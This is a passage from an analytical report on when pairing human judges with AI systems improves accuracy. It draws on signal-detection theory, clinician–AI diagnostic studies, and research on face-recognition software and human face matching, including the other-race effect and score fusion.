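| 0.9 | 86.3% | 85.5% | 81.5% |

At r = 0.3, D² is 4.45/0.91 = 4.89, so D is 2.21, compared with 2 for the better judge alone. The best weights favour the better judge by about 1.7 to 1, but averaging gets most of the gain and doesn't require calculating weights. At r = 0.75, D² is 1.75/0.4375 = 4, the same as the better judge's squared ability, so even the best weights gain nothing, and averaging is 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the better judge alone. For these two judges, averaging stops helping once r passes 0.53.

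The ceiling in the row for 0.75 is misleading. It is almost five points above the better judge's accuracy, but no rule that uses the two impressions can improve on that accuracy. The weaker judge's impression is a blurred copy of the better judge's, and the blur sometimes pushes it to the correct side of the threshold, so the weaker judge is right on about 30% of the better judge's errors. These lucky corrections count towards coverage, but nothing in either impression distinguishes them from the more numerous cases where the blur produced an error.

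Amin and colleagues model how such a correlation arises. Each judge averages a set of equally informative cues, and two judges' averages correlate because some cues are in both sets. Ability is proportional to the square root of the number of cues, so a better judge who uses 16 cues and a weaker one who uses 9 have abilities in the ratio 4 to 3, as in the example. The correlation is the number of shared cues divided by 12 (the square root of 16 × 9). It reaches 0.75 when the better judge also uses all 9 of the weaker judge's cues. A face examiner who notices only things that the software already measures is like the weaker judge in this case.

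With 3 shared cues, r is 0.25, and the best combination of the two judges' impressions is right 87.0% of the time. If the judges could pool all 22 different cues, they would be right 88.0% of the time. Two summary scores do not show which part of each comes from the shared cues, so exchanging reasons could in principle help more than exchanging scores.

In the cue model, r can't exceed d₂/d₁. The last row of the table, where r is 0.9 and the best combination improves again, requires a disturbance that affects both judges but carries no information about identity, such as harsh lighting that makes all faces look alike. The best weight on the weaker judge is then negative. That judge's impression mostly reflects the lighting, so subtracting part of it removes some of the lighting's effect from the better judge's impression. The mathematics is sound, but using a negative weight in practice is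 risky because it depends on a precise estimate of r and requires an officer to move away from a colleague's opinion.

People can weigh evidence in roughly this way when the task is simple. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, had eight people read a display of nine gauges and decide, alone or in groups of up to seven, which of two states had produced the readings. In some conditions, group members saw partly the same readings, so that r was 0.25. Groups did better with more members and worse with correlated information. Pairs came fairly close to the theoretical best, and larger groups fell further short. When some members had more reliable gauges, the groups gave those members more weight. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, people judged the source of pairs of stars whose positions were correlated, and adjusted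 for the correlation about as the theory prescribes.

The importance of similar abilities is harder to confirm with small samples. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* related how evenly matched two people were to how far the pair outperformed its better member. The relationship was positive, as in earlier work, but not statistically significant. All the pairs had an ability ratio above 0.6, so none came near the 0.41 at which averaging independent judgements would stop helping.

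People who work with software seldom know which evidence it has used, and they often treat its answer as independent of their own, so their task is harder than the one these volunteers faced.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much the face programs IR50 and LightCNN could gain from being combined. Their accuracies correspond to abilities of about 3.45 and 3.30, and they share as many errors as two such judges would if r were about 0.85. The best combination would then be right on 96.1% of the face pairs, against a ceiling of 97.5%. After counting the new errors it introduced, it would make about 17 fewer errors than IR50's 231. That is less than a fifth of the 94 IR50 errors that LightCNN avoids, which shows why a coverage of 41% can lead to a very small gain. The estimate treats false positives and false negatives as equally common, which they were not.

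### Can equally accurate judges run out of gains?

For two judges of equal ability d, the formula reduces to D² = 2d²/(1 + r), which exceeds d² whenever the correlation r is below 1. Guo and colleagues reach a different conclusion from a similar bell-curve model. They claim that a pair can beat its better member only if the correlation of their errors stays below a limit, which for equally accurate judges is about equal to their accuracy. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time would then gain nothing once their errors correlate at about 0.8.

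The two correlations are on different scales. Guo and colleagues use the correlation of errors, which is based only on whether each judge was right or wrong, whereas r is the correlation between the judges' underlying impressions. For two judges who are each 80% accurate, an error correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an r of about 0.96. At that r, the formula still gives the pair a tiny gain, from 80.0% to 80.2%. The judges disagree on 64 of every 1,000 cases, and the best combination of their judgments gets about 34 of those right, compared with 32 for a coin flip.

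The disagreement comes from what Guo and colleagues assume about cases on which the judges differ. They argue that as the correlation rises, the remaining disagreements concentrate on cases where neither judge is confident, and they treat these as guesses among which no rule can reliably pick the right judge. But in their proof, the chance of picking the right judge falls to one half only as the correlation approaches 1. One half is the break-even point for equally accurate judges, so the argument rules out a gain only at a correlation of 1. At any lower correlation, the judge whose impression lies further from the threshold is always slightly more likely to be right.

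The figure of 0.8 comes from assuming that the limit equals the accuracy, a shortcut used here outside its range. For equally accurate judges with accuracy a, the paper's formula for the limit reduces to a²/(1 − a). At 50% accuracy this gives 0.5, which matches the shortcut, but according to a footnote the formula is exact only near chance. At 80% accuracy it gives 3.2. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the formula sets no limit there or at any other accuracy above about 62%.

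The paper's formula for the best possible team accuracy has a similar problem. For two independent judges who are each 80% accurate, it gives 97.7%. Both judges are wrong on 4% of cases, so the pair can reach at most 96%. The signal-detection formula gives 88.3%.

Guo and colleagues also tested their limit on 4,000 pairings of people with image recognition models. The average gain was 4.2 percentage points below the limit and 0.3 points above it, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8 for the latter. That interval includes both the zero gain required by the theorem and the 0.2 points the formula predicts for two judges of 80% accuracy, so these data cannot show which is right. The practical advice still holds, because two equally good judges with heavily correlated errors can gain very little from being paired. But a gain is impossible for such a pair only if the judges report their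 confidence so coarsely that their disagreements become ties. With bare yes-or-no answers and evenly divided errors, two equally accurate judges gain nothing at any correlation, even zero.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

The best weights depend on r, which an institution has to estimate from records of both judges. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask what can go wrong without such records. They assume that each judge gives a calibrated probability for every case, so that, for example, 90% of the image pairs a judge rates as 90% likely to show the same person do show the same person. A strategy is a fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a decision, such as averaging them or following the more confident judge.

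They call a strategy reliable if it never does worse than the *less* accurate of the two judges, whatever the cases are like. This is a much lower standard than beating the better judge. They prove that the only reliable strategies are those that always follow the same judge, except when the other is completely certain. Any other rule for combining the two opinions will do worse than both judges on some collection of cases.

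The proof constructs such a collection, and the table shows a small example for plain averaging, with two judges, A and B, and 1,025 pairs of photographs.

| Pairs | Truth | A's probability of "same" | B's probability of "same" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Different people | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 900 | Same person | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 25 | Same person | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In a hypothetical example, judges A and B each estimate the probability that two face photos show the same person. In the first 100 pairs, the photos show different people, and A says 0.9 while B says 0.2. In the next 900, they show the same person, and A says 0.9 while B says 1. In the last 25, they also show the same person, but A says 1 while B says 0.2. Both judges are calibrated, since 900 of the 1,000 pairs that A rates 0.9 show one person, as do 25 of the 125 pairs that B rates 0.2. A gets the first 100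 pairs wrong and B gets the last 25 wrong. The average of their estimates is above one half for every pair, so it repeats all of A's errors. In another 1,025 pairs, A and B swap roles. Each judge then errs on 125 of the 2,050 pairs and is 93.9% accurate, while the average errs on 200 and is 90.2% accurate. Following the more confident judge fails on the same 200 pairs.

A and B have perfect complementarity in this example, yet two sensible rules for combining their answers do worse than either judge alone. The rules don't use the fact that whenever one judge gives a probability of 0.9 and the other gives 0.2, the photographs show different people. An institution that kept both judges' answers and later learned the truth would notice this pattern, and a rule based on those records would make no errors on these pairs.

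The theorem therefore describes the worst case for a rule chosen without knowledge of how the two judges' answers are related, and it doesn't imply that gains are impossible or even unusual. If impressions follow the bell curves of the signal-detection model, plain averaging can do worse than the better judge but never worse than the weaker one. Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods of combining opinions either assume independence or learn from data which judge to trust and when. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, for example, assumes independence and shows that a majority of voters who are each more often right than wrong is more likely to be right than a single voter. Since nobody can guarantee that a person and a program err independently, Peng and colleagues recommend learning from data.

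The exception for certainty suggests a simple division of labour, in which one judge decides every case unless the other is certain that the first is wrong. For example, a person might override software that has matched a child with an elderly man. Being 95% sure doesn't guarantee that an override is safe, because that 95% is an average over all cases, and the person may be right much less often when the software disagrees.

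The result also depends on scoring each decision as right or wrong. If the pair instead reports a probability and is scored by its squared distance from the truth, averaging the two judges' probabilities never does worse than the less accurate judge.

The theorem covers the rules that Peng and colleagues consider, which can use a separate probability from each judge for every case. This is much broader than the description by Campagner and colleagues, who say it is about rules that use only the two judges' overall accuracies.

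### What clinicians did with their disagreements

Campagner and colleagues sort cases into eight combinations, according to whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision were right. If the pair never overturns an answer that both judges gave, it is more accurate than either judge alone exactly when two conditions hold. The pair must be right more often than wrong when it sides with the person against the machine, and also when it sides with the machine against the person. If one judge is more accurate overall, only the cases where the pair sides with the other judge need checking.

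A more general version drops the restriction on overturning shared answers. The gain over the machine, counted in cases, is then

(the pair sided with the person, who was right) − (it sided with the person, who was wrong) + (it overturned a shared error) − (it overturned a shared correct answer)

and a matching sum gives the gain over the person. These sums are bookkeeping and hold for any set of decisions, so no experiment could refute them. They are also available only after the final decisions have been made and scored. Their use is in locating where a pair loses or gains.

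Campagner and colleagues give the eight counts for seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the answer of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. The counts let us calculate the ceiling and how well the clinicians settled their disagreements with the machine.

| Task | Clinician alone | Machine alone | Final decision | Ceiling | Disagreements settled correctly | Needed to match the better judge |
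|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 55% | 68% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 52% | 68% |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 56% | 57% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 58% | 55% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 86% | 52% |

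Every pair had a ceiling at least nine points above its better member, but only three of the seven beat that member. The knee MRI and colitis pairs had the same ceiling, yet the knee MRI pair scored three points below its better member and the colitis pair scored about one and a half points above. The successful pairs differ from the others in the last two columns. The radiologists reading knee scans resolved their disagreements slightly less accurately than a coin flip would have.

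Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a machine's clear advantage makes the person less willing to correct it. The counts suggest instead that the clinicians were willing to overrule the machine but often did so on the wrong cases. In those four studies they kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. In the MRI study they did so 440 times and were wrong 238 times.

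The colitis study shows that a second look can also correct errors that the clinician and the machine share, which the ceiling excludes. Its clinicians made 70 more correct decisions, out of 4,336, than they had made alone. Settling disagreements with the machine accounted for 33 of these. The other 37 came from cases where the two had agreed. In those cases, the clinicians corrected 52 shared errors but changed 15 shared correct answers to wrong ones. A workflow that sends only disagreements back for review would have lost more than half of the gain.

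The largest gain, nine points, comes from the smallest study, which had 288 decisions on 12 X-ray images, so a few unusual images could account for much of it. In five of the seven studies, researchers simulated the machine's answers, so human and machine errors may overlap differently than they would with a working product. The two studies that used a real system, on X-rays and colorectal lesions, had the largest gains.

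## Where people and face recognition software err

The counts from the seven medical studies show how well clinicians settled their disagreements with a machine, but not why clinicians and machines erred on different cases. The face study by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues partly explains this for its own task, because the researchers knew which kind of error each program made on each pair of photographs and asked people what differences they saw between the faces.

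### The programs, the photographs and the judges

The two programs, IR50 and LightCNN, use methods that other researchers published in 2018 and 2019. Their developers trained both on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection that Microsoft released in 2016. It held about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, about 76% White, 14.5% Black and 6.6% Asian. Microsoft withdrew it after a *Financial Times* investigation in 2019 found that many of the people in it had not consented and did not know they were included.

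Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues ran their test on DemogPairs, a set of 10,800 photographs designed to reveal demographic bias. It has 18 photographs of each of 600 people, who fall into six equal groups: women and men whom the set's makers labelled Asian, Black or White. On the usual benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, IR50 errs on 0.22% of pairs and LightCNN on 0.60%, but on DemogPairs both err on more than 4%.

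The human judges came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and lived in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The analysis uses answers from 162 people. Three of them judged each pair, one who self-identified as Asian, one as Black and one as White. They answered the question "Are they the same person?" with "No", "Probably not", "Not sure", "Probably yes" or "Yes". Anyone who didn't answer "Yes" saw the pair again and rated how alike the two people were in gender expression, ethnic appearance and apparent age.

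Because the panel's verdict was the average of these answers, confidence counted, and one "Yes" cancelled out two answers of "Probably not".

People saw 543 pairs, made up of the 363 machine errors (237 false negatives and 126 false positives) and the sample of 180 pairs that both programs got right.

### What counts as a machine error

The study has two versions, a long preprint and a shorter paper for an October 2025 workshop on trustworthy AI, and they define a machine error differently. The preprint counts a machine error when at least one of the two programs is wrong. In the workshop paper, Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues average the two programs' similarity scores and count an error when the average gives the wrong answer. Both versions report 363 errors.

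Only the preprint's definition fits the figure of 363, which is the number of pairs that at least one program got wrong. Averaging the two programs' scores repeats the 137 errors they shared. On the other 226 pairs, one program was right, and the average falls on the same side of 0.5 as whichever score is further from it. Averaging would therefore produce 363 errors only if the wrong program's score were further from 0.5 on all 226 pairs.

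The preprint also gives two figures for the accuracy of the averaged scores, 93.5% in one place and above 95% in another. The lower figure is close to the accuracy under the "at least one" rule, and it would make averaging less accurate than either program alone. If the higher figure is right, averaging produced at most 273 errors, so at least 90 of the 363 "machine errors" were pairs that the averaged scores classified correctly.

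The choice of definition affects how useful people appear to be. An institution with two programs would normally combine their scores, and the errors that remain after averaging include every pair that both programs got wrong. People found those pairs harder than the rest, so their coverage of an averaged machine's errors is probably lower than of the 363.

### False positives and false negatives

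When the two photographs showed different people, the panel corrected 120 of the machine's 126 false positives (95% coverage) and made no errors on the 90 easy pairs, which is close to perfect complementarity.

The panel did much worse when the photographs showed the same person. It answered "different people" on about 30% of the 327 same-person pairs, or about 98 of them. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues do not report how many of these errors fell on the 237 pairs that a program also got wrong. If all 98 did, coverage would be 59%, the lowest possible figure. The researchers also report that people's errors were concentrated on the pairs the programs got wrong. The panel's error rate on those pairs must therefore have been at least 30%, or 71 errors, so coverage was at most 70%.

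| Pairs shown to people | Number | Panel errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, at least one program wrong | 126 | 6 | 95% |
| Different people, both programs right | 90 | 0 | – |
| Same person, at least one program wrong | 237 | 71 to 98 | 59% to 70% |
| Same person, both programs right | 90 | 0 to 27 | – |

Coverage over both kinds of error is between 71% and 79%. For same-person pairs it is at most 70%, the level at which people's and the software's errors would be independent. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the difference that Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues measured between people's answers on the two sets of pairs was too large to be due to chance. Even so, the errors on same-person pairs are far from overlapping completely.

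The 30% doesn't show how often people fail to recognise the same face across two ordinary photographs, because a program had already failed on 72% of the same-person pairs they saw. Scaling the sample up to all 5,460 pairs, and again assuming that half show the same person, gives a very wide range. If the panel made no errors on the 90 easy pairs, it would make about 98 false negatives, far fewer than the machine's 237. If it made 27 errors on those pairs, it would make about 820. The panel and the machine would be about level if the panel had wrongly rejected five or six of the 90.

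Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues describe people's error rate on same-person pairs as high compared with the machine's, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. They do show that a person reviewing the software's rejections will miss at least 30% of the wrong ones on these pairs, while a person reviewing its matches will miss about 5% of the wrong ones.

### Pairs that both programs got wrong

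The pairs on which both programs failed were also harder for people, though in different ways for the two kinds of error.

People made more mistakes on same-person pairs that both programs got wrong than on those that only one got wrong, probably because some of these pairs show a person who looks different in the two photographs.

When both IR50 and LightCNN misjudged a pair of different people, human participants mostly shifted from "No" to "Probably not", which was still correct. The difference was clear for pairs that only IR50 got wrong, but not for pairs that only LightCNN got wrong, where a gap of that size would arise by chance about 17% of the time. The statistical tests compared the whole spread of answers, so they can detect a loss of confidence even when the number of errors hardly changes.

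People's ratings are also distributed differently from the software's. The programs' calibrated scores cluster near 0 and 1, while people's answers spread across the scale. The ratings differed significantly even when both judged a pair correctly, but not detectably when both wrongly rejected a same-person pair. This is a problem for any rule that uses the ratings to tell which one is right, because neither rating stands out on the errors they share.

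When people wrongly matched strangers, their ratings clustered near "Not sure". A rule that gives less weight to hesitant answers might catch such mistakes, but the evidence for it comes from only six pairs.

The three members of a panel often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 across all the pairs, using a version of the measure for more than two judges. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also report a kappa of −0.05, which they describe in one passage as the value for the pairs the machine got wrong and in another as the value for the pairs people got wrong. The second reading is more plausible. On the machine's errors, panels called nearly all the strangers different and most of the same-person pairs the same, and judges whose answers follow the truth in that way agree more often than chance predicts. Selecting only the pairs that a panel got wrong lowers kappa, as it did for the two programs.

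### What people notice and software ignores

People are rarely fooled by the software's false positives, and Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues think this is because people rely on gender expression and ethnic appearance. When people rated the two faces in a false positive as different in either respect, they tended to give a firm "No". When they rated the faces as similar in both, they were more likely to say "Probably not". Gender expression was more closely associated with their answers than ethnic appearance was, perhaps because lighting changes how a person's ethnicity looks in a photograph.

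The order of the questions weakens this evidence. People rated gender expression and ethnic appearance after deciding about identity, so some may have reported differences that fitted the answer they had just given.

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only a face's apparent sex or race. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial programs this way in 2019. They used photographs of 132 women and 170 men to compute the average difference between groups, such as male and female faces. Adding that difference to a photograph produced a face that looked like the other sex but kept the person's individual features. Each program then compared the altered face with an unaltered photograph of the same person.

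Five of the six programs accepted at least 88% of the faces with a changed sex, and the sixth accepted between 30% and 43%. Acceptance rates varied more for White faces changed to look Black, from 0% to 76%. The program that did best on ordinary tests, with six errors in 700 comparisons, accepted nearly all the faces with a changed sex and 76% of the men's faces with a changed race.

A lenient threshold alone probably doesn't explain this program's results, because the program also rejected between 95% and 100% of the different-person pairs in the ordinary tests. Hancock and colleagues suggest that the networks best at ignoring irrelevant variation, such as lighting and age, are also the most likely to ignore variation that people find decisive. They did not test people on the altered pairs, and they point out that accepting such a pair isn't really a mistake, because the underlying face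 is the same.

Networks can detect sex and race when set up to do so. Hancock and colleagues used one of the six programs to classify the apparent sex and race of every face and so check that their alterations had worked. A developer could therefore add a rule that rejects any pair that differs in apparent sex or race. Hancock and colleagues leave it to public debate whether such a rule is desirable. The rule would remove the false positives that people catch most easily, so the software would become more accurate and its remaining errors would overlap more with people's.

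Many of the same face pairs are difficult for both people and networks. Hancock and colleagues ranked the pairs in four matching tests by the networks' scores and by how often people got them right. The human and network rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 for same-person pairs and 0.27 for different-person pairs. Correlations between networks were much higher, at 0.72 and 0.57. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* compared people's similarity ratings with a program's scores and also found a higher correlation for same-person pairs (0.54) than for different-person pairs (0.43).

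In both comparisons, people and software agreed more about how alike two photos of the same person look than about how alike two strangers look. The errors in the face study follow that pattern. But the correlations are moderate, so some same-person pairs that the software gets wrong should be easy for people.

### Features that specialists use

Forensic specialists learn to compare faces feature by feature, and the features they rely on may provide evidence that a program lacks. In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026) studied 27 such specialists from US federal agencies. On each trial, a specialist saw the faces of two different people and a third, fully covered image of one of them. The specialist could uncover this image one feature at a time, choosing from nine features such as the ears, eyes and nose. Specialists gained 100 points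 for identifying the person correctly, and lost 200 for a wrong answer and 30 for each feature they uncovered after the first.

Specialists who chose which features to see decided after a single one in 76% of trials, and they chose the ears most often. Across all trials where specialists saw just one feature, they were right 93% of the time with ears and 94% with foreheads, but they seldom chose foreheads, so that estimate is much less certain. They were less accurate with noses and chins. Apart from the ears, how often specialists chose a feature had little relation to how accurate they were with it.

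The specialists also adapted to the faces in front of them. When a feature looked much the same on the two visible faces, they tended to uncover something else. When the experimenters set the order, specialists made 35% of their decisions after one feature if the most similar features came first, and 55% if the most different came first. Accuracy stayed high in both conditions because specialists asked for more evidence when the first feature gave them little information.

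In the cue model, a second judge adds most when it uses evidence the first does not have. Face recognition programs commonly work on an image cropped around the face. A specialist who examines the ears adds new evidence if the crop cuts them off, but may add little if the program already measures them. Hahn and colleagues did not test this, because their study did not include software. One of the two faces in their task also always matched, so specialists never had to conclude that neither did, as they might in a real comparison.

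Hahn and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling untrained people to attend to the most informative features made them more accurate overall but also increased false positives. Giving a reviewer similar instructions could therefore weaken the advantage that people showed over the software in the face study.

### The other-race effect

People tend to recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues looked for it by calculating how often each group of judges was wrong on pairs in which both photographs had the same ethnic label.

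| Judges | White faces | Black faces | Asian faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 45% | 20% |
| Black | 55% | 4% | 2% |
| Asian | 18% | 6% | 9% |
| Software | 9% | 7% | 9% |

White judges did best on White faces and were wrong on 45% of the Black pairs, while Black judges were wrong on 4% of those pairs. Black judges were wrong on 55% of the White pairs, which is worse than guessing. But Asian judges did best on Black faces, and they made more errors on Asian faces than Black judges did. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues call this partial evidence for the other-race effect, the tendency to recognize faces of one's own race more accurately.

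The rows for people should not be compared directly with the row for the software. The software's error rate of 7% to 9% must be for the full set of pairs, because the programs failed on a large share of the pairs that people saw. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues do not say whether they weighted people's error rates in this table to match the full set.

The gaps are also far larger than other research would suggest. *The Effects of Handedness Consistency* cites recent meta-analyses and describes the other-race effect as reliable but small. *Investigating the other race effect* (2023) tested 100 White and 95 Black participants in the United Kingdom on the same 40 pairs of unfamiliar faces and measured their accuracy by AUC. White participants scored 0.81 on both White and Black faces, while Black participants scored 0.87 on Black faces and 0.83 on White faces.

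The 55% is especially surprising given one leading explanation for the effect, that people become skilled with the kinds of faces they see most. Black people who live in European countries see White faces constantly, so by this explanation they should be fairly good at telling them apart. Each judge in the face study saw only about ten pairs, and a difference between the pairs that each group received could have inflated the gaps. The table is useful evidence that judges' backgrounds matter, but its figures are too uncertain for an institution to plan around.

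Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, give evidence for how the other-race effect arises. They recorded the brain activity of East Asian and White participants looking at faces, and used the recordings to reconstruct how the participants perceived them. In the recordings, other-race faces were harder to tell apart than same-race faces. They appeared to lie closer together in the mental "space" in which people locate faces, which would make them easier to confuse. Participants also tended to perceive other-race faces as more typical and younger than they were.

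People may also need to look at different features in different faces. In an eye-tracking experiment, Burgund, Zhao and colleagues (*Different features for different races*, 2024) found that Asian, Black and White viewers all changed which features they looked at depending on the race of the face. A checklist of features that works well for one group of faces may therefore work less well for another.

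Whether the effect produces false positives or false negatives matters for a human-machine pair. *Spotting missing or wanted people* notes that in memory experiments it often appears as false alarms, in which people think they have seen an unfamiliar other-race face before. If the same happened when people compared photographs, they would become worse at recognising that two people are different, the judgement at which they were best in the face study. Research on matching is less clear. *Investigating the other race effect* describes an earlier experiment in which White participants did worse with Asian faces only when the photographs showed different people, while Asian participants did worse with White faces only when the photographs showed the same person. The table above combines the two kinds of error, so it cannot show which one the judges made.

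The two programs showed no other-race effect, although three-quarters of their training images were of White people. Networks can develop one, however. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, trained 1,224 networks only on photographs of White adults, varying the number of people and the number of images of each. They tested the networks on new pairs of White faces and on pairs of Asian faces. The AUC was about the same for both groups with fewer than ten training images, but 0.175 higher for White faces with 10,000 or more. Training improved performance on both groups, but much more on White faces.

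These results probably differ because of how many faces from the less represented group each training set contained. The 6.6% of MS-Celeb-1M that shows Asian people amounts to about 660,000 images, more than twice as many as in the largest training set that Guy and colleagues used. Once a network has been trained on enough faces from a group, the group's share may matter less. The network in *Investigating the other race effect* also did very well on both White and Black faces, although about 85% of the people in its training set were White.

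That paper also reviews evidence that the size of the effect varies greatly between programs and grows on harder pairs. A program with equal error rates on DemogPairs may therefore have unequal ones on blurred security camera images.

### How far the findings carry

In the face study, people almost never judged two different people to be the same person, but this result depends heavily on which pairs they saw. Some of the different-person pairs differed in gender or ethnicity. Hancock and colleagues used tests whose different-person pairs had been chosen to look alike, for example by matching age, hair colour and eye colour. On the three tests with equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, individuals wrongly matched 20% to 25% of the different-person pairs.

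A panel of three does better than one person, but not by enough to explain the difference. If three people each err independently on 20% to 25% of such pairs, a majority of them will be wrong on about 11% to 16%, and more if they tend to make the same mistakes. The panels in the face study were wrong on 6 of 216 pairs, or under 3%, even though a program had misjudged more than half of them. Hancock and colleagues' best program made almost no errors on the look-alikes. When strangers closely resemble each other, as in the look-alikes that searches of large databases produce, people may be worse than programs at judging both kinds of pair.

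The judges were untrained, with an average age of 27, and spent about half a minute on each pair. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* puts the average person's error rate on unfamiliar faces at 10% to 30%, depending on the test, with some people nearly perfect and others barely above chance. A panel of the best performers would make different errors. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, tested 270 Berlin police officers on real police material and found that laboratory tests of face recognition were only a limited guide to which officers would do well.

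The programs also declared a match whenever the similarity score exceeded 0.5, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally serious. At that threshold, 35% of the machine's errors were false positives. If people's coverage of each kind of error stayed the same, raising the threshold until only 5% of the errors were false positives would reduce overall coverage from 71–79% to 60–71%. Lowering it until 80% were false positives would increase overall coverage to 88–90%. Coverage of each kind would change too, because the errors would fall on different pairs, but people would probably still add more to a program that matches too readily than to one that rejects too readily.

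Finally, both programs are several years old and learned from the same photographs, so some of their errors may come from those photographs rather than from face recognition in general. A newer program with other training data would make fewer errors, but it isn't obvious which kind would remain. The most accurate networks that Hancock and colleagues tested left people almost nothing to correct on ordinary pairs, but they were also the most likely to accept a face whose apparent sex or race had changed. If that held for real photographs, better software would make the errors that people can easily catch rarer without eliminating them. The evidence so far comes from six 2019 programs and computer-altered faces.

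## Which people to pair with the software

The crowd workers in the face study had no training, and a more skilled partner would make different errors. An institution that wants a second judgement on the software's comparisons has to decide whose judgement to add and how to combine the two. Researchers have studied score fusion, one way of combining them, for about twenty years. The person and the software rate each pair of photographs separately, and a formula merges the two ratings. Because the person never sees the software's score, it can't sway their rating the way it can when people review the software's answer.

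### How score fusion works

In their 2025 paper, Phillips and colleagues fuse the ratings in three steps. The person rates a pair from 1 (same person) to 5 (different people). The software measures the distance s between its embeddings of the two faces. This number has its own scale, so a formula moves it onto the person's:

rescaled score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

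s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest distances in the whole test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest ratings people gave. The fused score is the plain average of the person's rating and the rescaled score.

Suppose the distances run from 20 to 120 and the ratings from 1 to 5. A pair with a distance of 50 is 30% of the way along the software's scale, so its rescaled score is 2.2, which leans towards "same person". If the person answers 4, the average of the two scores is 3.1, which is almost undecided. If the person is more confident and answers 5, the average rises to 3.6, which leans towards "different people".

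The formula matches the ends of the two scales but not how the values spread between them, and that spread determines how much each judge affects the average. A single pair with a very unusual photograph and a distance of 220 would stretch the software's scale. The pair at 50 would then score 1.6, and the pair at 120 would drop from 5 to 3. Nearly all the software's scores would lie between 1 and 3, so the person's ratings, which run from 1 to 5, would affect the average much more. An institution that uses fusion on live cases also has to take the smallest and largest distances from past comparisons, because it doesn't know the future ones.

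Phillips and colleagues report that two people gain about as much from discussing a case as from averaging their judgments, but averaging works equally well when one partner is a program.

### What two decades of experiments found

The first experiments used algorithms that predate today's neural networks and photographs taken under different lighting. In *Fusing Individual Algorithms and Humans Improves Face Recognition Accuracy*, O'Toole, Jiang and colleagues (2006) paired individual people with individual algorithms and found that the pairs' error rates were on average 47% lower than those of the algorithms alone. They fitted the weights for each pair, and the best balance between person and algorithm varied so widely that they advised against using one weighting for everyone. The 47% figure doesn't show how often a pair was also more accurate than the person in it, because it compares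 each pair only with its algorithm.

In *Fusing Face-Verification Algorithms and Humans*, O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (2007) combined the scores of seven algorithms using fitted weights, then tested the combination on data left out of the fitting. It made half as many errors as the best single algorithm. Adding people's ratings brought it close to perfect accuracy.

Neither experiment included professionals. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested 184 people, including forensic examiners, who prepare evidence for courts, and forensic reviewers, who make quicker comparisons to generate leads. Fingerprint examiners and students were the control groups. Everyone rated the same 20 pairs of face images, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people. The researchers picked pairs that earlier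 algorithms or good student judges had often got wrong. Everyone except the students had three months for the test. Four neural networks published between 2015 and 2017 rated the same pairs.

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, used another set of 20 hard pairs, the annual proficiency test of a European network of forensic institutes. They tested ten neural networks and human participants, including forensic laboratories that submitted a joint answer from a team of two to seven people.

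| Judges | Phillips and colleagues (2018), median AUC | Towler and colleagues, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories (teams) | – | 0.97 |
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Forensic reviewers | 0.87 | – |
| Super-recognizers | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | – |
| People without face training | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Networks | 0.68 to 0.96 | 0.88 |

In the 2018 study, averaging one examiner's ratings with the best network's scores gave a median AUC of 1.0, higher than averaging two examiners' ratings did. Averaging an examiner with either of the two middle networks was about as accurate as averaging two examiners. Adding the weakest network, which was no more accurate than a typical student, didn't improve on the examiner alone.

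The score of 1.0 is less impressive than it looks, because 20 pairs allow only 96 comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair. The best network alone ordered 92 of them correctly, so an examiner who helped it reach 1.0 corrected only the other four, and the test couldn't measure any improvement beyond that. NIST, the US government's standards institute, where several of the researchers work, noted at the time that forensic laboratories did not yet combine examiners and software this way in real cases.

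Towler and colleagues also found that pairs and trios mixing people with networks almost always beat all-human and all-network groups of the same size. Combining networks with each other helped little. Most of them have similar designs and were trained on similar photographs, and the network whose scores correlated least with the rest helped the others most. Combining networks today therefore seems to help less than combining the seven algorithms of 2007 did.

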